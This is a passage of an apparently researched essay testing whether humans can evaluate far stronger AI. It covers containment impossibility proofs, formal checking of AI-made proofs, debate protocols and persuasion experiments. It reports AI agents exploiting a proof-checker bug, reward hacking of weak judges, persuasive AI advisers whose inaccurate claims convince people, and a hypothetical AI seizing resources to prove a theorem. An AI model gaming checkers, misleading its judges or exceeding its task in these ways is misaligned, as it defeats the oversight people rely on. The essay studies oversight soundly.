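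1. It runs some other program, T, on an input, I, without any contact with the outside world.
2. If T ever stops, it carries out an instruction that harms people.

The first stage cannot hurt anybody, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops. A perfect test for harm, applied to HaltHarm, would therefore show whether T stops. Since T and I can be any program and any input, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

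They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. It follows that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes far beyond this result.

### Which programs the theorem covers

HaltHarm is a very simple program, and the assumption about running any program is not specific to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine, meaning one that can carry out any computation. A patient clerk therefore meets the condition. They also observe that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not lead to a nuclear war, yet people open apps every day. Yuan (2021) reports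 on the technology site Synced that Alfonseca thinks full control is impossible for human-level AI too, and that he asked whether anyone can control a human in all circumstances.

In an essay on the EA Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point with a calculator. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, but manufacturers still make reliable calculators. Both impossibility results follow from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no method can determine for every program whether it has that property.

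But people who build a machine want to know about that machine, and don't need a method that works for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, mathematicians have no procedure to prove or disprove every statement, but they can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It grants that nobody may in practice predict all the consequences of a complex system, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

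The theorem also requires the test to always give an answer and never make a mistake. A more cautious inspector could drop the first requirement and ban every program that contains HaltHarm's harmful instruction, which is in plain view. That would wrongly ban some versions of HaltHarm that never get past their first stage, but nobody would be harmed. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in programming. Compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run, use type systems to restrict what programmers may write so that they can guarantee certain properties before the program runs. Harmful actions by an AI are harder to identify. The same bank transfer can pay a wage or a bribe, so an inspector who banned everything that might do harm would ban most useful actions.

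In the journal version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate tests are possible, and that at best people can make the error rate as small as they like but cannot make it zero. The 2016 preprint does not include this passage.

### Machines designed to be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and propose building AI only from parts that people have already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve safety. Designers could build an unlimited number of different systems this way. The simplest design starts with a model that is guaranteed to stop and adds a program that judges each output. The system replaces every output the program rejects with a harmless stock answer.

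The guarantee is easily lost when a language model runs as an agent. A model that produces a limited amount of text always stops, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not, and approving each output does not amount to approving everything the agent does. Melo and colleagues would therefore limit the number of steps an agent can take. They also admit that the main practical difficulty is writing the judging program. If this program approves a plan because it cannot analyze the plan correctly, the filter will let the plan through. The design therefore answers the objection from computability but not step 2 of the scale argument, the claim that people cannot evaluate the plans they see.

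Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs could do what people want from a superintelligence. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program behaves as intended, has worked for highly restricted tasks such as scheduling trains. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must take in the state of the world and cannot be restricted in this way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that it is up to builders to show that a system is safe, and that people have no promising way to make a highly intelligent system that is unable to run arbitrary programs. These are reasonable worries about engineering, but neither follows from the theorem. A system might also be able to run any program without being able to act on the result.

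Complexity makes checking harder. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with the busy beaver problem, the problem of finding the program with a given number of internal states that writes the most symbols before stopping. No single method works for every number of states, and the methods must become more complicated without limit as the number rises. The five-state champion takes 47,176,870 steps to finish. When the paper appeared, about 40 other five-state machines were still unresolved, and a volunteer project settled the five-state case only in 2024. But complexity in a program's rules is different from scale. Five-state machines, which are not intelligent in any worrying sense, occupied researchers for decades.

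Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, allows that an algorithm could certify one fixed system, though this may take impossibly long. But he proves that no algorithm can determine, for every currently safe system that rewrites its own code, whether it will still be safe after its next change. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of staying safe. A designer could build a system that makes only changes that pass a check. Gumbau Mezquita would count that as giving up generality, but his theorem does not establish how much useful ability would be lost. He also argues that a second AI could not do the checking, because any supervisor good enough to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI. That assumption is doubtful, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

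Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to avoid the objection about arbitrary programs by arguing about one particular system. They say that no thinker can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. If people had a simple procedure that predicted whether a highly intelligent system would act safely, the system could apply the procedure to itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance. They conclude that no such procedure can exist. They concede that they have no first-principles argument for the claim about deliberation. The claim also seems too strong for their purpose, because a parent who is still deciding what to cook for dinner can be sure that it will not be poison, and a safety check needs only that sort of knowledge.

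### How much past behaviour can tell

These results apply to perfect prediction and have little bearing on partial prediction. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated what observers can infer about an agent's choices in a new situation from only a record of what it did in an old one. They assume that the agent has some internal model of the world and chooses whatever is best according to that model. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of each decision in the old situation, and that observers know what the agent is trying to achieve.

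An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one decision. To do that, they must show that the decision would be worse than some alternative according to every internal model that fits the record. If they can rule out all decisions but one, the agent is strongly predictable.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to maximise recoveries. Blood pressure affects recovery too. Suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level, z. With only these two options and no other information about the patient, observers can rule out treatment B exactly when

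P_A(z and recovery) + P_B(z and no recovery) > 1

The first term is the share of all patients on A in the record who had blood pressure z and recovered. The second is the share of all patients on B who had blood pressure z and did not recover. The outcomes of patients who already had blood pressure z show what will happen when the drug sets it to z. Observers can't tell from the record how the other patients would respond at z, so they have to allow for the possibility that A would fail for all of them and B would cure them.

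If the first share is 0.8 and the second is 0.5, then under the new drug at least 80% of patients on A will recover and at most 50% of those on B, so a competent AI will not choose B. The sum is 1.3, so the condition holds. In the example that Bellot and colleagues work through, only two patients in five had blood pressure z, and the shares are 0.4 and 0.2. Treatment A might cure as few as 40% and B as many as 80%, so observers cannot rule out B. They cannot rule out A either, since the corresponding sum is 0.2. Two internal models fit the record equally well, and nobody who has only the record can tell which one the AI has learned. In one, A cures 80% of patients and B cures 20%; in the other, A cures 40% and B cures 80%.

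Records from several different situations narrow the range of possible models. But if observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, they cannot rule out any models. Nor can they if they know nothing about how the AI's real goal relates to recovery. If they can assume the two are closely related, they can still infer something, though less than before. Predicting who will win at chess likewise depends on knowing the players' goal.

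The condition does not refer to the agent's capability. Competence even helps the observers, because a muddled agent might choose B when every sensible model favours A. Great scale could still make prediction harder indirectly, if a more capable system got into situations less like any in its record.

### Predictable outlines

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* still makes a strong claim. It argues from Turing's result, and from Kurt Gödel's theorems about statements that a formal system can't prove, that powerful enough AI models will be irreducible and unpredictable. A process is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find its exact state after a million steps is to go through all of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that irreducibility need not be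 a reason to give up on prediction.

Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and rule 146 produces patterns that look random. They divided its cells into blocks of three, gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1, and looked at the row every third step. The row of blocks exactly follows rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink by one block at each end, so we can predict that a stretch of nine blocks will be gone after 15 of the original steps without tracking individual cells.

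They found some simplified description for 240 of the 256 rules, although many of these descriptions were themselves complicated. The evidence also has a gap, because nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110, the only rule in the set with such a proof, has a simple outline, but all it lets us predict is that a certain pattern of five cells, if present at the start, disappears after the first step and never comes back. So a process can be irreducible in detail and still have a predictable outline, but the outline may not include what people want to know, such as whether an AI will hurt anybody.

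### Small errors and large harms

The proofs rule out certainty for programs of every size, including ones that people already run. This gives step 1 some support. But step 4 requires a superintelligence to differ in kind from a clerk or a smartphone, and the proofs give no reason to think it does.

An error rate that people accept for phones might be too high for something more dangerous. If a test misses one harmful program in a million, and a million harmful programs go through it, the chance that at least one gets past is about 63%. That would be acceptable for phone apps that drain the battery, but relying on the same test would be reckless for a system that could do irreversible damage on a large scale. Alfonseca and colleagues think it is not obvious that the practical safety of today's software would carry over to a superintelligence, and they accept that computability theory cannot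 settle the question.

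## Machine-made mathematics: results that are hard to find and easier to check

The claim that people cannot evaluate what a far larger system shows them (step 2 of the scale argument) should be weakest in mathematics, where statements are exact and checking an answer can take far less work than finding it.

Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. By one account, finding these factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Trying every prime in turn would take more than ten million divisions to reach the smaller factor, and although theory let Cole skip most of them, many remained. His audience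 could check the factors with one multiplication, without knowing how he had found them or whether he was honest.

Cole claimed that something existed and could show it, but other claims have no such short evidence. The claim that White can force a win in chess covers every reply Black could make at every turn, and nobody could read through them all.

### Questioning a cleverer prover

A checker can still verify many claims of this kind by asking random questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power, who may be lying, tries to convince a checker who has little time. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such a checker can verify exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. "Moderate" here means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. The theorem, known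 as IP = PSPACE, covers the claim that one side can force a win in a board game, as long as the rules end every game after a moderate number of moves.

Shamir built on a method by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, which is easiest to understand with a sum. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3 gives the values 3, 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 17. A lying prover might tell a checker who has no time to add up the values that the total is 18.

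1. The checker asks how the total depends on x, meaning for a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true answer is 5x + 6, which gives 6 + 11 = 17. To defend 18, the prover has to send something else, such as 6x + 6.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 66, so the prover must now defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 66. It is really 56.
3. The checker asks for a formula for g(10, y). The true answer is 10y + 23. The prover needs two values that add up to 66 and sends 10y + 28.
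4. The checker picks a random y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 98, but the checker works out g(10, 7) directly and gets 93, which exposes the lie.

The prover escapes only if a random number happens to fall where the false formula and the true one agree. The formulas 6x + 6 and 5x + 6 agree only at x = 0. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 values to add, but the checker would need only 100 rounds of questions and one calculation at the end. If no variable appears to a higher power than its cube, and the checker draws from 10^18 numbers, the liar's chance of escape is at most 3 in 10^16. (The real protocol does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

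The theorem holds however much cleverer the prover is than the checker, so a gap in ability does not by itself prevent evaluation. But the checker needs an exact statement of the claim and must make unpredictable choices, since a liar who knew them in advance could prepare for them. An honest prover also has to work out the true formulas, which for the hardest claims might be beyond any machine anyone could build, including a superintelligence. Some researchers have drawn on the theorem to propose debates between AI systems, but mathematicians mostly check machine-made results with a simpler tool.

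### Seventeen million lines

A formal proof is written so that a small program can check every step. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, this program is called the kernel. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to understand the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, but does not need to read the proof.

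The largest test of this arrangement came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points with real part 1/2. The location of these points determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. The proof has 17 million lines, which would take a person about 24 years to read at ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year.

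The next day, volunteers certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for confidence, using criteria from a blog post that had appeared eight days before the proof:

- **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- **The files compile.** Dozens of people ran them without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
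- **The files prove that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- **The steps are valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It records that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems relied on only three standard axioms, and that one independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes. He ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company behind the proof, so it helps that other people repeated them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong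 only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that, assuming set theory, they cannot accept a false proof.

Almost nobody can yet explain why the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis works. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution.

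A second proof was announced on the same day. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written it without AI, in a draft of more than 900 pages that he said was far from ready. Mathematicians were still working through it at the end of November. Unlike the other proof, it is still in doubt, even though a person could read it in a few weeks and the other would take decades.

### When checking costs more than finding

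Most of the mathematics that AI produced in 2026 was less thoroughly checked when it was released. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and were grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof.

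For those, Cole's advantage is reversed, because the model can find a proof faster than a referee can read it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven of them relevant, that only one had a formal check, and that he expected acceptance to take time. Another mathematician found even the list of summaries overwhelming, at about 40 pages. This is Wiener's problem of understanding that comes too late. Specialists can probably evaluate any one of these papers, but not hundreds as fast as the model writes them.

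The delay matters because some of the papers were wrong. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, which undermined the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. The withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, as thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expected most of the collection to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders have little idea how often the model produces a convincing proof of something false.

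International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release did not endorse the findings. One of the best-known claims is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had worked through that proof by 19 October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts it with other recent AI proofs. Alpöge's theorem, which shows that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, has since confirmed the claim by another route.

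Mathematicians sometimes cannot evaluate a proof because they do not have it, rather than because of its scale. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe particles and forces. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company withheld the 1,147-page proof from other mathematicians while a committee of five physicists considered it.

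### The theorem and the paper

OpenAI's other major claim shows what can go wrong even with a formal proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for decades mathematicians had asked whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours putting the result into Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens. Reading them all would take about 65 lifetimes at the speed assumed earlier, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need to read any of them.

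The theorem allows an outside force to act on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D say that some fluid with a suitable smooth force breaks down. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims C and D. That leaves open whether a fluid can break down without being pushed. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through "a controversial loophole", apparently this one. A proof checker would be no help in that dispute, which is about which question the institute meant to ask. (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.)

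Mathematicians then found that the Lean proof differed from the proof in the 166-page paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a small example of how this happens. They gave OpenAI's chatbot a wrong argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so anyone who took the successful check to confirm the original argument would have been misled.

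In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma (an intermediate result) bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The two proofs use different methods, and another bound in the paper is hard to compare with its Lean counterpart. When the researchers asked the chatbot to look for discrepancies in the lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. Confirming this meant comparing two formulas, so a machine's help with evaluation can itself be easy to check.

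Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative lemma in other work cannot rely on the Lean check. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the proofs about containment, this argument is about a method that must work for every text, and people can still compare one paper with one program.

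The paper has also taught people little. Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper, although mathematicians believed it to be technically correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that it might help the field after serious rewriting. This matters because mathematicians had hoped that a solution would bring new tools for understanding turbulence, which they do not get from knowing only that the theorem is true.

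### Evaluating without following

These cases separate understanding a result from evaluating it, which step 2 tends to treat as the same thing. Nobody fully follows the Riemann proof, yet people have evaluated it about as thoroughly as they have evaluated anything. So a result being far beyond human understanding does not show that people cannot judge it. In this case, however, they have judged only whether one exact statement follows from accepted axioms.

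Lean does not check whether a result is new. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a paper in which each result has a Lean certificate. The company said that none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper closely told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

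Proof checkers are also programs, and they can have bugs. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) saw some AI agents exploit a bug in a proof checker while others reported it. The volunteers who certified the Riemann proof reduced this risk by using several checkers. They also ran the checkers on an export of the proof that could not execute code, because checking the original files would have meant running code written by the proof's author, which could have been malicious.

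A correct result also does not show what a system did to obtain it. Understanding AI cites a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing hardware. Its proof might pass every check, but Lean could verify only the proof, and the people who asked for it would have needed to evaluate the AI's plan for producing it.

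Most plans have no formal statement whose proof would settle whether they are good. Suppose an AI proposes to merge two hospitals and predicts that patients will not suffer. Engineers could write a model of the hospitals and prove that waiting times in the model never exceed a limit. The proof would make the calculation trustworthy, but people would still have to judge whether the model resembles the hospitals and whether waiting times are what matters. They may be no better at those judgements than before.

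How much this matters depends on whether skill in mathematics carries over to such plans. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Understanding AI considers the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In that case, AI would be furthest ahead of people where they can most easily check its work. But if AI trained on testable problems also became far better than people at running hospitals or companies, people would have to judge its plans there without a proof checker.

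## Experiments in which a weaker judge evaluates a stronger system

A manager who has to approve the hospital merger cannot check the plan with a proof checker such as Lean. Researchers in scalable oversight are working on other ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system, usually by having one AI system help people check another. Their experiments are the most direct tests of step 2 outside mathematics, although all the systems involved fall well short of superintelligence.

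### Two systems argue and a judge decides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method that researchers have studied most. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Because the systems are trained to win, the judge's verdicts shape what they learn to say. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make telling the truth a system's best strategy.

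*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large piece of code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function gives the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a code library. The first system cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up which version is in use, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

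In theory, debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to read. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the amount of a debate a judge must inspect grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the calculation in dispute. Making the calculation a thousand times larger therefore adds only a fixed amount of reading. This would help with Wiener's worry that understanding comes too late. But the result applies only to the judge's effort, and the debaters still have to find the step that matters.

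### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mostly on simple physics questions with surprising answers. They found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often give a long argument containing a mistake that an equally expert opponent could not locate. This problem, known as obfuscated arguments, is the main objection to debate.

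Cole's number, 2^67 − 1, shows how it can arise. For 27 years after Lucas's proof, mathematicians could know that the number had factors without knowing what they were. Suppose a dishonest debater in those years claims that it is prime. Its smaller factor must be below about 12.15 billion, so the debater divides that range into 122 blocks of up to 100 million numbers and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows that there is a false claim but can only guess which, and a judge who picks a claim at random will pick a true one 121 times in 122.

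Here the honest debater could explain Lucas's proof instead. But in the physics debates, honest arguments were often long too, and a dishonest opponent could say that they must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge would then hear the same objection to both good and bad arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer is prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side can express doubt without having to find the flaw:

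1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. The prover chooses one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim up in turn, and so on until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points by correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities, and later rounds are worth more. The estimator can treat exactly one of the 122 blocks' claims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each claim a probability of 121/122 while rejecting the argument as a whole. Whichever block the prover chooses, its claim is probably true, in which case the estimator's probability was off by only 1/122. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator using computation comparable to the prover's can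 keep any dishonest prover's average gains small.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims' probabilities cannot greatly change the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so if each has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 8%. An argument in which 122 steps must all be right is not stable. If each step has a 2% chance of error, the errors could be distributed so that at least one step is always wrong and the argument always fails.

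If the honest prover has only an unstable argument, the method rejects it even though it is true. This errs on the side of safety, but a judge would lose good plans that depend on many exact steps. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, report a protocol for problems with stable arguments that no other can beat, provided the protocol uses human judgements only as answers to its questions. The theory also leaves open what happens when people make systematic mistakes about the simplest claims. And its guarantee concerns rewards on average, so a judge can still get a particular debate wrong. (An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the coauthors found and fixed.)

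### Debates with human and AI judges

Early experiments had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about a text. Its own, longer debates, in which the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, did help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that this worked with strong human debaters but not when the language model GPT-4 took their place. It adds that when the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. So part of the benefit in the earlier studies probably came from debaters passing on evidence rather than helping the judge reason.

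In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The debaters had no text hidden from the judges. The judges were 507 people across five experiments, none of them experts in the subjects. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate about them, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

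Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be the false one, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised the share most, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These improvements are real, but a judge who is right 58% of the time does only slightly better than chance, and few hospitals would want to rely on one. On a related question that the debate had not covered, Carro and colleagues found a rise from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges varied. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

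*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests an explanation for such differences. The researchers used programming problems and visual logic puzzles for which they could establish the right answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

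One of the successful pairings had the widest gap in solving ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played proposer and critic, could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%. A judge can confirm that a solution contradicts one of the puzzle's examples without being able to find the right solution, much as Cole's audience could check a multiplication. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and it is uncertain whether the method would work as well for a plan that can't be checked against examples.

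A critic can also introduce errors. In earlier work that Elasky and colleagues describe, critiques written by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the models sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so a more capable critic does not necessarily make the judge's task easier.

People may also use a weak judge to train a strong system, which is called weak-to-strong supervision. Burns and colleagues showed that this can bring out abilities in the strong model, according to Elasky and colleagues. But a strong model may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training by debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. The paper warns that its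 judge and trained model had similar designs and training data, whereas a gap between people and superhuman AI "may involve qualitatively different failure modes".

### When one persuasive system advises a person

Most people who consult an AI system hear from one adviser, with no opponent to correct it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive such an adviser can be. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a chat unrelated to politics.

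The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points, still about four fewer than the AI.

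The fourth experiment, which used real money, gave a similar result. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. It replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

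Participants' feeling that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A human judge's sense of being convinced, or of having learned something, is therefore poor evidence that an AI adviser is right.

This supports the weaker version of step 2, in which people could evaluate what they see but do not do so in time. Slowing the system down removed its lead over the best human persuaders, which suggests that the lead did not depend on arguments beyond human understanding. Participants were also giving opinions rather than checking facts, so someone whose job was to audit an AI's claims might be harder to mislead. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders'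 effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. However, a short-lived change of opinion is enough for an adviser that needs only one signature.

### How the odds change with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game in which an opponent tries to thwart the overseer, and had language models of different strengths play both roles. They gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

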